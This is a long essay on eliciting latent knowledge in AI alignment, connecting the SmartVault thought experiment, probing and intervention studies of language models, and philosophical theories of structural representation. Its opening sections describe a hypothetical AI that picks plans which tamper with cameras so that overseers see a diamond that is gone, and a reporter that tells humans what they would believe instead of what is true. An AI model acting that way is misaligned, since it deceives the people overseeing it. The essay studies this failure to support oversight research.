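# Structural representation and the notion of latent knowledge in AI alignment

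## The latent knowledge problem and the terms it needs

In AI research, latent knowledge is information about the world that a trained model holds and uses but does not state in its outputs. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting the model to report that information. The problem is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. It matters because the people who oversee a system often see only some of the effects of its actions. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for the research nonprofit Alignment Research Center, gave the problem its name and its standard example.

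The problem rests on the assumption that a network that learns to predict something will build up information about whatever produces it. Gerlach's announcement of a talk by Christiano, *Eliciting latent knowledge*, gives the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in the video because doing so lowers its error, even though it outputs only frames. Whether the model literally infers anything is partly a philosophical question. One answer comes from the theory of structural representation, which holds that an internal structure represents something when it mirrors the relations among that thing's parts and the system relies on the mirroring.

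### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that guards a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are together too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's core is a *predictor*, a trained network that takes in camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People rate forecast footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search procedure picks the sequence of actions whose forecast has the highest predicted rating.

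The problem arises with plans that nobody can understand. Such a plan might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond whatever happens in the room. The predicted footage for that plan looks perfect, so the system chooses it. More cameras would help for a while, but a good enough search may find a plan that makes all of them show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues do not want people to have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system meant to guard it.

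The forecast was still correct, because the camera does go on showing a diamond. After the tampering, the footage no longer depends on the room, so it seems that the predictor must have represented the tampering in some way to get this right. This intuition underlies the problem, and it is persuasive but not conclusive. The predictor could instead have learned a shortcut, such as that footage stays the same after certain kinds of action sequences, and have no internal state that represents tampering.

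If the predictor has the information, the developers try to extract it by adding a *reporter*, a component that uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People have to label the reporter's training examples, so the developers use easy scenes, in which a weaker AI runs the vault and people can tell what happened. They hope the reporter will also answer correctly in hard scenes.

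To show how that hope could fail, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor works by inference in a Bayes net, a graph whose nodes are variables and whose arrows mark which variables depend on which. The predictor might have a node for every point in space, whose value is whatever occupies that point. A human's picture of the same scene has a single node for the diamond's location, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". One possible reporter, the *direct translator*, searches the predictor's points for the diamond and sets the human node to match, so the node holds what the human should believe given what the predictor represents. Another, the *human simulator*, takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and sets the node to what a person would conclude from seeing them.

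In scenes that people can label correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers. A person watching an ordinary failed robbery concludes that the diamond is safe, and the predictor's nodes also place it on the pedestal. Training adjusts a reporter only by comparing its answers with the labels, so both reporters get the same loss (the error score that training tries to reduce), and the data don't determine which one training produces. Mistaken labels favor the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes and so gets a lower loss. The reporters disagree only in the case of the tampered camera, where the direct translator answers "no", the human simulator answers "yes", and nobody can check which is right.

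The same paper has a version of the problem exact enough to write down. The world is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, and the humans in it see only how many cells are alive in each block of 1,000 by 1,000. The predictor assigns a probability $p(\tau)$ to each history $\tau$ of the whole grid that fits the observations so far. Humans think in terms of objects, for instance a pattern of five cells that drifts diagonally. Asked how likely it is that object $o$ is at place $l$ at time $t$, the direct translator computes

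$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{the cell pattern of } o \text{ is at } l \text{ at time } t \text{ in } \tau]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the pattern is there and 0 if it is not. The human simulator computes

$$\sum_\tau p(\tau)\,P_H(o \text{ is at } l \text{ at time } t \mid \mathrm{obs}(\tau))$$

where $\mathrm{obs}(\tau)$ is the series of cell counts that history $\tau$ would produce and $P_H$ is the probability a human would assign after seeing those counts. The direct translator looks at cells. The human simulator discards the cells and keeps the counts. The two sums are equal whenever a human who saw the counts would be both certain and right, and they come apart when a history produces the counts of an object without the object, which is this world's version of the fake diamond.

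In the Game of Life, a person can write down the function that maps an object to its cell pattern. Nobody has such a function for a trained network, and Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot say precisely what it should do or why it should exist. They guess that the predictor's model and the human's model both predict well because each stands in some "real" correspondence to the same world, and that the direct translator chains these correspondences, going from the predictor's model to reality and then from reality to the human's model. This guess may fail where the predictor's categories do not match human ones, a case known as ontology mismatch. Even where the categories match, the guess still needs an account of what the correspondence is and what it takes for a predictor to know something through it.

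### What "know" means here

Christiano and colleagues often put "know" in quotation marks and state that they have no formal definition of it. They use informal criteria, several of which concern whether the information helps the model achieve a lower loss, and leave the final decision to human judgement. This suits their method, in which one person proposes a training strategy and another invents a case that defeats it. The second person also specifies how the predictor works internally, including which node represents tampering. A real network has no labelled nodes, so it is unclear from the start whether it knows anything about tampering.

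Definitions from epistemology, the philosophical study of knowledge, do not carry over easily. The traditional definition is justified true belief. *Belief in the Machine* (2024), a study of how language models handle claims about belief and knowledge, starts from a version of this, true belief for which one has adequate evidence. It notes that since Edmund Gettier's counterexamples, most philosophers have thought that knowledge requires something more, but they have not agreed on what. *Defining Knowledge* (2024) adapts five definitions to language models, including a simpler one from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is just true belief. Sartwell still excludes lucky guesses, because he thinks a belief must be part of a system of related beliefs and so does not count a guess as a belief.

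Neither definition suits the SmartVault case. Both require belief, and whether a network has beliefs is a harder question than whether it holds information. People who want to know about the diamond also don't care whether the predictor's representation of the room is justified. The worrying cases are those in which the predictor is right and the human is wrong, but a direct translator only reports what the predictor represents, so if the thief's trick also fools the predictor, the translator gives the wrong answer.

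A definition of latent knowledge can also require too little. *Are language models rational?* (2024) distinguishes a model's knowing something from people's coming to know it by interacting with the model. People can learn from information that is merely stored in a model, just as they can learn a tree's age from its rings even though the tree doesn't know its age. Latent knowledge therefore has to be more than stored information, though it can be less than justified true belief. The definition at the start also requires the information to affect what the model does. Most of the disagreement about latent knowledge is over what kind of effect is required.

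### Structural correspondence

A smoke alarm is either silent or sounding, and its sounding correlates well with fire. A town map is useful in a different way. Suppose it has dots for the station, the church and the school, and a line between two dots wherever a street runs directly between the two buildings. A visitor at the station who wants to reach the school sees no line between them, but sees that both are joined to the church, so she walks by way of the church, along streets she has never seen. She could not have found this route from any single dot, and relied instead on the pattern of lines matching the pattern of streets.

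Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence. Artiga (2026), in *Understanding Structural Representations*, takes the definition from Nicholas Shea, and it goes as follows. Take a set of internal states $v_1, v_2, \dots$, the *vehicles*, and a relation $R$ that holds between some of them. Take a *target*, the thing represented, with parts $h_1, h_2, \dots$ and a relation $R^*$ that holds between some of those. There is a structural correspondence between the two if and only if some function $f$ maps the vehicles onto the parts of the target and, for every $i$ and $j$,

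$$R(v_i, v_j) \leftrightarrow R^*(f(v_i), f(v_j)).$$

On the town map, $f$ takes each dot to its building, $R$ holds between dots joined by a line, and $R^*$ holds between buildings joined by a street. If the printer adds a line between two dots whose buildings are not joined by a street, the condition fails for that pair.

The two relations can be of different kinds. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, gives the example of place cells, neurons in a rat's hippocampus that each fire most when the rat is in a particular spot. Cells for neighbouring spots have strong excitatory connections, so the strength of the connection between cells mirrors how close their spots are, although the cells need not lie next to each other.

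Even a smoke alarm meets the definition. If "sounding" maps to smoke and "silent" to clear air, $R$ is "is louder than", and $R^*$ is "has more smoke than", the condition holds. Artiga gives a similar example from nature, a cell in a cricket's ear that switches on at the ultrasound of a hunting bat. If the cell fires 50 times faster when on than when off, and the bat's call is 20,000 times higher in frequency than the background noise, one relation maps onto the other, which gives the cell the required correspondence.

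So the difference between an alarm and a map must lie in what each system relies on. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, illustrate this with a thermostat in which a metal strip bends with the temperature and switches the furnace. If someone altered the strip so that its shape at 33 degrees was closer to its shape at 17 than to its shape at 34, the series of shapes would no longer resemble the series of temperatures. But the thermostat would work as well as before, as long as each temperature still produced its own shape and each shape still set the furnace correctly. If the dots on a map were rearranged in the same way, its user would get lost. Like the thermostat, the cricket uses the individual states of its cell but not the relations between them, whereas someone with a map uses both the dots and the relations between them.

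A system is usually said to *exploit* a correspondence when its processing depends on the correspondence and the correspondence explains the system's success. A *structural representation* is an internal structure whose correspondence with a target the system exploits. Without the exploitation condition, the notion would be close to empty, because correspondences are everywhere. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. There may well be some way to pair a person's neurons with objects around her so that differences in shade mirror some relation among the objects. But nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's shade, so it would be odd to conclude that the shades represent anything.

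### Activations, probes and interventions

*Activations* are the natural candidates for vehicles in a neural network. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input. A toy layer with three units might produce (0.2, −1.3, 0.8) for the words "The keys to the cabinet". Those numbers fix a point in three-dimensional space, and a layer with thousands of units gives a point in thousands of dimensions. Relations among such points can serve as $R$. Williams describes an experiment by Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark in which activity along certain dimensions followed the order of events in time, so a prompt about one event gave a value between those for earlier and later events. In this case, $R$ is "lower along this dimension" and $R^*$ is "happened earlier".

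Gurnee and Tegmark found this with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain the method with grammatical number. To continue "The keys to the cabinet" correctly, a language model has to predict "are" rather than "is", because the verb agrees with "keys" and not with the nearer noun. To find out whether a layer contains information about the subject's number, researchers collect the layer's activations for many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, train a probe on some of them to distinguish singular from plural, and test it on the rest. If the probe does well, the activations contain that information.

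An *intervention* is a deliberate change to an activation, made to see what changes downstream. In the same example, researchers remove the information about number and leave everything else as it was. If a model that used to get agreement right now continues with "is", it must have been relying on that information. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study in which erasing number information damaged subject–verb agreement, so the model in that study was using it.

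That result is not guaranteed. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of the method, attributes its main limitation to the probe and the model being separate systems. The probe learns to use whatever in the activations helps it predict its labels, and its score doesn't depend on how the model uses that information. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, one reason a probe can use information that the model doesn't is that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that later computation never reads.

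In an experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), networks learned a simple task on inputs that also varied in another property, which the experimenters had distributed as random noise unrelated to the right answers. The networks still encoded this property, and probes could recover it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) mentions a further problem, that probes often do well even on control tasks whose labels are linguistically meaningless, so a good score may depend heavily on what the probe itself has learned. It proposes intervening on the model by removing the probed property from the activations, then measuring how much worse the model does at its main task.

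*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the gap for truth, a property much closer to latent knowledge. It starts from a probe that separates true from false using the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a Google language model. The study broke the probe's direction down into features with a sparse autoencoder, which expresses an activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. It then ranked the features in two ways, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's behaviour was to each. The two rankings were only weakly related, with an overlap of about 12 percent and a rank correlation of 0.10. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27 percent of the model's outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6 percent and mainly disturbed the probe's own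 reading. Switching off randomly chosen features flipped 1 percent.

I would not read this as showing that the probe was worthless.

Some of the information the probe picked up affected the model's answers, but the probe's accuracy did not show which part. Changing even the best set of features left most outputs the same, so the model may carry much of the relevant information somewhere the probe did not measure.

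The size of the gap also depends on the network. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) studied parent relations in a hierarchy, such as that between a research topic and its wider field, in four language models. All four encoded these relations so that a simple linear method could read them. In two of Meta's Llama models, the directions the method found also had a fairly strong influence on which words the model predicted. In Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, the relations were often just as readable, but intervening on the directions changed the predictions only weakly. A finding that one model uses what a probe can read is therefore poor evidence about other models.

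Suppose someone trains a probe on the SmartVault's predictor, and it detects tampering almost perfectly in every test that people can check. The probe may have found the state that leads the predictor to forecast a diamond on the screen, or it may equally have found information that correlates with tampering but that the predictor never uses. If a probe can read a property from a network that doesn't use it, what else must be true before we can say that the predictor knows the diamond is gone?

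## Knowledge as information the network uses

A probe that detects tampering shows that the predictor's activations contain information about tampering. The simplest proposal for what more knowledge requires is that a network knows about some fact Z if a feature of its internal processing carries information about Z and the network does better at its task because of that. The feature doesn't have to resemble Z or belong to any larger pattern. A single number that is high when someone has tampered with the camera and low otherwise would be enough, if it improved the predictor's forecasts.

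The proposal excludes the tree, which gains nothing from the record in its rings, and information left in an activation that no later layers use. It also doesn't require a theory of how networks organise what they have learned, so it can apply to a network whose workings nobody understands.

### The seven criteria

Christiano and colleagues come close to this view in an appendix on what "knowledge" means. They imagine a model that answers a question Q with A when another answer, A′, is better, and list seven criteria that would together strongly suggest the model knew A′ was better. In the SmartVault, Q might be "Has anyone tampered with the camera?", with "no" as A and "yes" as A′.

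Four of the criteria concern the question and its wording. Q must plainly be about something in the world, Z, both in this case and in the training examples. A and A′ must be very different, so if they are estimates of a quantity, the gap between them must be large compared with the uncertainty about it. Z must have observable effects that people roughly understand, such as a covered lens giving a black picture. Finally, the model must capture how people use the relevant words well enough to predict what they would say about Z in hypothetical cases, and to answer Q correctly wherever a person could work out the answer, if doing so lowered its loss. If a model meets these four criteria and still answers "no", the answer can't be explained by an ambiguous question, a trivial difference or a missing concept.

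The fifth criterion is that Z matters to the loss, meaning that the best output depends on Z and the same outputs would have had very different losses if Z had been different. Tampering meets this criterion because a working camera and a tampered one produce different footage. The diamond's location, however, may stop mattering once the camera is replaying old footage.

The sixth criterion comes closest to a definition of knowledge. Some feature of the model's computation must be robustly correlated with Z, and that correlation must cause the model's lower loss. Suppose one unit in the predictor has a high value whenever an action sequence ends in tampering, and later layers respond to a high value by predicting that the old picture continues instead of computing what would come into view. The forecasts are then accurate after tampering because the unit tracks tampering, and they would get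 worse if the unit took high values at random. Another unit might track tampering just as closely, but if no later layer used it, its correlation would not lower the loss. A correlation that isn't robust doesn't meet the criterion either. For example, a unit that tracks the length of the action sequence might correlate with tampering throughout the training data but stop doing so when the search procedure finds a short way to tamper.

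The seventh criterion applies the same idea to the actual case. The model's output must have a much lower loss in the real world, where A′ is right, than it would have had if A had been right, and the same internal feature must explain the difference. Suppose the thief has left with the diamond and the predictor forecasts footage of a diamond on its pedestal. That forecast is correct because someone tampered with the camera. A working camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the forecast would have been badly wrong. The criterion holds if the tampering unit produced the forecast.

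None of the seven criteria concerns relations among internal states. A smoke alarm wired to a sprinkler would satisfy the sixth, since the alarm's state correlates with fire and that correlation makes the building burn less often. In their discussion of interpretability, Christiano and colleagues allow for the simple case in which one neuron stands for whether there is a diamond in the room, so someone could find out just by looking at that neuron.

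Christiano and colleagues don't offer the list as an analysis of knowledge. The criteria are not necessary conditions, and they say they don't know how to test them in an arbitrary case. They allow that a case could meet all seven criteria and people might still feel that the model didn't really know. They think this does little harm for now, because the known approaches to eliciting latent knowledge all fail in cases where the model clearly has the knowledge.

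Christiano and colleagues use Bayes nets, whose nodes and arrows mirror the parts of a situation, as a test case rather than as a claim about how real models represent the world. A predictor could work by inference in a Bayes net, so a training strategy meant to work for every predictor has to work for that one. They expect any real model to reason in a messy way, with simple heuristics, correlations and different methods for different situations, though they think a realistic predictor would probably use something similar to Bayes net inference for part of its reasoning. They are less inclined than earlier writers on the problem to presume that a predictor's internals would resemble a world model.

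### Correlation, use and misrepresentation

The sixth criterion closely resembles a view that the philosopher Nicholas Shea defends in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018). Shea holds that a part of a system can represent something by carrying correlational information about it, if that information helps to explain how the system performs a "task function", which is a robust behaviour that natural selection or learning has stabilised. He accepts this informational view for only some representations, because he thinks a part of a system can also represent something through structural correspondence.

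Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that task functions are easier to identify in a trained network than in an animal, because the network's developers wrote down its training objective. If the task function is low loss, Shea's condition and the sixth criterion are nearly the same. The match is less close for language models, because developers train them on one objective and then on others, and the models also pick up new tasks from examples in a prompt, which may or may not count as learning in Shea's sense.

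Harding aims to turn conditions that many philosophers accept into tests. She proposes three conditions for a pattern of activations $h$ to count as representing a property $Z$ of the input. The activations must carry information about $Z$, the system must use that information to perform its task, and the activations must be capable of misrepresenting $Z$.

A successful probe is enough to establish information. If $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards, and $L$ is the probe's expected loss (the average penalty for its predictions), then

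$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h) \ge H(Z) - L.$$

Suppose half the sentences in a set have plural subjects, so $H(Z)$ is one bit. If a probe's expected loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether the subject is plural.

Harding makes the usual intervention test for use stricter. The intervention must make plausible probes for $Z$ less certain, leave probes for other properties almost unchanged, and make the system's output worse. The second condition guards against wrongly concluding that the system uses $Z$. In her example, the language model BERT correctly completes "The man with the children ___ at us" with "waves" rather than "wave". Suppose researchers remove information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer prefers either verb. BERT may have been using number, but if the intervention also scrambled the information about which noun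 goes with the verb, that alone could explain the result.

*Amnesic Probing* removed information by repeatedly training a linear probe and deleting the directions it relied on, until no linear probe succeeded. Harding notes that a non-linear probe can sometimes still recover the property afterwards, so a model might go on using it without the experiment detecting this. The deletions can also remove information about other properties, because the directions for different properties overlap. The experiment can then suggest that the model uses a property when it doesn't.

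To test for misrepresentation, Harding reverses the intervention. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. They would change the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, again leaving the rest unchanged. If BERT then assigns a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

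Information and use together amount to the sixth criterion. Misrepresentation is an addition to the seven criteria, which describe cases in which the model is right. The SmartVault example requires it because a thief could fool both the predictor and the owner. We can call the predictor mistaken about the camera, rather than merely uninformed, only if we can say what its activations represented.

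Whether the information must help the system *succeed* is disputed. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that he thinks are jointly sufficient for representation: an internal state carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it makes robust behaviour towards that thing possible, and the state plays a causal part in the behaviour. He deliberately does not require success. Someone who navigates by a map of Toronto held upside down will reliably get lost, but she is still using the map, so it would be strange to say that she has no map.

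The objection is weaker for trained networks than for tourists, because a network can achieve low loss without getting things right. A model that developers trained to give false answers succeeds by giving them, and it may need accurate information to do so. But in conditions unlike its training, a network might use accurate information in a way that makes it fail every time, and its developers would still want that information. It therefore seems best to require only that the information helped the network during training, not that it helps on every later occasion.

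### Which information counts

A network passes Harding's test for information almost too easily. By a theorem called the data processing inequality, no computation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. The predictor computes its activations from the footage and the actions, so those inputs carry at least as much information about tampering as any of its layers. A powerful enough probe could detect the tampering from the inputs alone. If it detected the tampering from the activations instead, its success would be little evidence of what the network itself had computed.

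Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, measure information relative to whoever has to read it. Their example is encrypted messages from an opponent. In the standard theory, the messages are highly informative about the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are close to useless to anyone else.

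The definition starts with a family $V$ of predictors. Each predictor $f$ takes an observation $x$ and gives a probability distribution $f[x]$ over the possible values of $Y$, the thing to predict. It can also make a prediction with no observation, written $f[\varnothing]$. The uncertainty about $Y$ relative to the family is the lowest average penalty that its predictors can reach or approach:

$$H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[x](y)\big], \qquad H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log f[\varnothing](y)\big].$$

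The usable information is the amount by which the observation lowers it:

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X).$$

If $V$ contains every possible predictor, this is the ordinary measure of information. With a smaller family it can be much lower. Suppose a lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up, and a layer of a network holds two numbers, 1 or 0 for each switch, with every combination equally likely. The two numbers determine whether the lamp is on, so they carry one full bit about it. But a linear probe can only weight the numbers, add them and turn the total into a probability. No choice of weights does better than guessing, so the information usable by linear probes is zero. If the next layer adds a third number, the product of the first two, the lamp is on when the first number plus the second minus twice the third equals 1. A linear probe can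 easily learn this, so the usable information rises to one bit. The ordinary information stays at one bit, because the third number is computed from the first two.

This suggests a better version of the informational view, in which the network holds information about Z in a form that *the rest of the network* can use. The right family of probes would then resemble the later layers. Harding makes the same suggestion, for instance that the probes should be linear if the later part of the system is linear, but she regards fully describing the family as an open problem. But later layers may not use all the information they could use. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the measure to downstream models, and the measure covers only what they *can* exploit in a representation.

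Control tasks address a more practical worry, that a probe may have learned the answers by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same 45, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb, and trained the same kinds of probe on these labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which word has which label. They define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

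| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one. But the large neural probe could memorise nearly any labelling, so its 97.3 percent accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but their selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make it easier to identify each word.

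If that explanation is right, a high score on the control task is partly due to activations that make words easier to identify, and not only to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports this problem for a method that prompts the model for the property instead of training a separate classifier on its activations. The method scored 74.48 percent on random labels, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, although other tests in the same study suggested otherwise.

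A control also has to test for the shortcut that a probe is likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning would lead to success when the experimenters patched them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by detecting how early a state came. One of the study's controls therefore shuffled the labels only among states from the same position. All 50 main probes still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they had found something beyond position. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1, the average gain was 0.284 for the Llama model in the study and 0.263 for the Qwen model. In most probing studies, though, the labels describe the input and not the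 effect of an intervention, so even a highly selective probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

### Answers a model never gives

The most direct attempt to measure knowledge that a language model doesn't express comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They define knowledge of a fact by the ability to rank answers. Take a question $q$, its correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and let $\Omega$ be all the pairs of one correct answer $a$ and one wrong answer $\tilde a$. Given some method $S$ of scoring answers with the model's help, the degree of knowledge is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

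$$K_q = \frac{1}{|\Omega|} \sum_{(a,\tilde a) \in \Omega} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,\tilde a)\big].$$

Knowledge is perfect when the scoring method ranks every correct answer above every incorrect one. A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities the model gives to words, and internal if it can also use activations. The model has *hidden knowledge* if an internal method ranks answers better than every external one by a significant margin.

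Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, chosen because the answers are hard to guess. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers, used another language model to grade them, and added the correct answer if it was missing. The three external scores were the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true when asked. The internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations for a question together with a candidate answer. They trained the probe on separate questions, most of which the model could already answer.

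The probe ranked answers better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The average relative gap was 40 percent, ranging from 14 percent for Llama to 57 percent for Gemma. In 9 percent of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and it never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs to rank. Ranking the answers by probability got three pairs right, asking the model whether each answer was true got five, and the probe got all eight.

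The probe can't have supplied these facts, because it is a linear classifier trained on other questions and has no way to store who makes which bus. Ranking candidates for the same question is also a stricter test than judging single statements, because a model can have low confidence in a wrong answer without containing any information about the right one. The results are good evidence that the activations contain information about which answers are correct, and that the models' own scores reflect it poorly.

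They are much weaker evidence that the models use this information. Gekhman and colleagues trained a new component to read the activations, but they didn't change any activations to see whether the model's answers changed. Their measure also conflicts with the informational view, because the less a piece of information affects a model's outputs, the more hidden the knowledge is by their definition, and the less reason there is to think that the information helps the model. For the Volvo B58, whatever Gemma's activations contained did not lead it to name the right company.

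The model may still use the information elsewhere. Perhaps the same direction in the activations helps the model judge whether an answer is true, but has too little influence when the model has to produce an answer. To test this, researchers could remove the information the probe reads, leave other properties alone, and check whether the model gets worse at judging answers. If it did, the model would have latent knowledge in the full sense. If nothing changed, the model would be more like the tree, which contains a record that people can read but that the tree doesn't use.

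### Whether structure is a difference of degree

Gekhman and colleagues admit that their definition tests each fact separately, although anyone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should presumably also know that it is in France. The informational view doesn't require knowledge of related facts either, so a network with a separate internal alarm for every fact would satisfy it. Philosophers call such alarm-like states *indicators*, and defenders of structural representation hold that they differ in kind from maps.

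Some philosophers deny this and argue that an indicator is a structural representation of the coarsest sort. Imagine a spring that stretches one centimetre for each full gram and doesn't move in between. Its length roughly mirrors the weight it carries, and a grocer could use it to weigh potatoes. A spring that moves only at every second gram is coarser, but it seems to represent weight in the same way, and so does one that moves at every fourth or eighth gram. Continuing the series eventually produces a spring that moves only once, at 100 kilograms. That spring is a switch, and it indicates a heavy load just as a smoke alarm indicates smoke. No step in the series turned a structural representation into something else, so these philosophers conclude that the switch is one too.

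They add that use determines what both maps and indicators represent. A simple enough map of Madison also fits other towns, and perhaps an office floor, and it is a map of Madison only because people use it to get around Madison. Similarly, a cell in a frog's eye that fires at flies also fires at small pellets, and it represents flies because of what the frog does when the cell fires. If so, structure seems to have no special role, and a theory of used information already covers maps.

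In *Structural Representation is Analog Representation*, Maley also groups simple devices with maps. He argues that structural representations are just analog representations, and typical analog representations, such as liquid thermometers, often have a single dimension. A thermometer is a less extreme case than the switch, however, because it has many levels in a fixed order.

Structuralists can grant that every indicator corresponds to what it indicates, because their claim is about which correspondences a system exploits. Shea's example is the vervet monkey, which has different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. One could order the calls by how high up each predator usually is, and that order would mirror a relation among the predators. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and do nothing with the order. The critics accept that the calls as a set are therefore not a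 structural representation, and maintain only that each call is one by itself. This concedes most of what structuralists want, since systems that rely on relations among their states still differ from those that don't, whatever one calls the second group.

The spring argument doesn't remove that difference. A village can also grow into a city in small steps, with no sharp boundary, but villages and cities still differ. A better objection concerns the thermostat with the scrambled strip, which Gładziejewski and Miłkowski use to show that indicators don't need structure. The critics compare it to a grid of brain cells in which the active cells form a square. If someone rearranged the grid into a single row, the active cells would still represent a square as long as later processing treated the same cells as neighbours. Similarly, the strip's shapes might mirror the temperatures once we account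 for how the furnace responds to each shape.

The comparison works for the cells because the later processing depends on which cells count as neighbours. It doesn't obviously work for a thermostat in which each shape has its own connection to the furnace, since nothing depends on how the shapes relate to one another. Williams quotes a condition from Jonny Lee and Daniel Calder that captures this difference. When a system uses a structural representation, its success depends on the *degree* of structural similarity between the representation and what it represents. For example, the more misplaced streets a map has, the more wrong turns its user makes.

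If the SmartVault's predictor has a single unit for tampering, researchers can switch that unit off and see whether the predictor's forecasts for tampered cameras get worse. If it has something more like a map of the room, they can also keep every state in place, change only the relations among the states, and see whether this produces the forecast errors expected from the new relations.

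## Knowledge as an internal structure the network uses

On the structural view, a network knows where the diamond is if it has something like a map of the vault and its forecasts are right because the map matches the vault. A single unit whose activation is high after tampering doesn't meet this requirement, however much it improves the forecasts. Strong structuralists think only structure can make an internal state represent something, while moderate ones, such as Shea, also accept correlation. Both think structure explains some successes that correlation can't.

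The philosopher Robert Cummins imagined a toy car that gets through a walled maze without sensing the walls. A card with a winding slot feeds through the car as its wheels turn, and a pin in the slot steers the car. The car gets through because the bends in the slot match the bends in the maze, and in a different maze it would make the same turns and hit a wall. Nothing in the car responds to walls, so a list of the things it detects could not explain why it doesn't crash.

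William Ramsey argued that detectors, by contrast, are only links in a causal chain. Smoke sets off the alarm and the alarm sets off the sprinkler, and saying that the alarm represents smoke adds nothing to this explanation. But an explanation of the car's success has to mention the match between the slot and the maze.

In *Structural representation and surrogative reasoning* (1991), Chris Swoyer says that such a match in structure lets people reason directly about a representation and draw conclusions about what it depicts. He calls this surrogative reasoning. The visitor with the town map did this when she worked out her route on paper. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie helped extend the idea from maps to minds, where no separate person reads the representation.

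### The rat's map

The structuralists' favourite example is the rat's place cells. Each cell on its own works much like an alarm for one spot, and a rat could use it to learn that the spot has food without using any relation between the cells. The rat's map is the pattern in which cells for neighbouring spots activate one another.

Rats seem to use these relations when they plan. Before a rat runs along a track, the cells for the track can fire in the same order as during the run. They can also fire in sequence while the rat is asleep, so the firing doesn't simply follow the rat's current position. Shea hypothesizes that the rat compares several sequences that lead to food and takes the route with the shortest one. If so, the steps between cells stand in for distances on the ground, and the rat chooses well to the extent that the two agree.

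Gładziejewski and Miłkowski propose a thought experiment to test whether a rat relies on the match between the co-activation pattern of its place cells and the layout of a maze. Experimenters would put the rat in a maze it had already learned and distort the pattern. If the rat relies on the match, it should get worse at finding food in proportion to the distortion.

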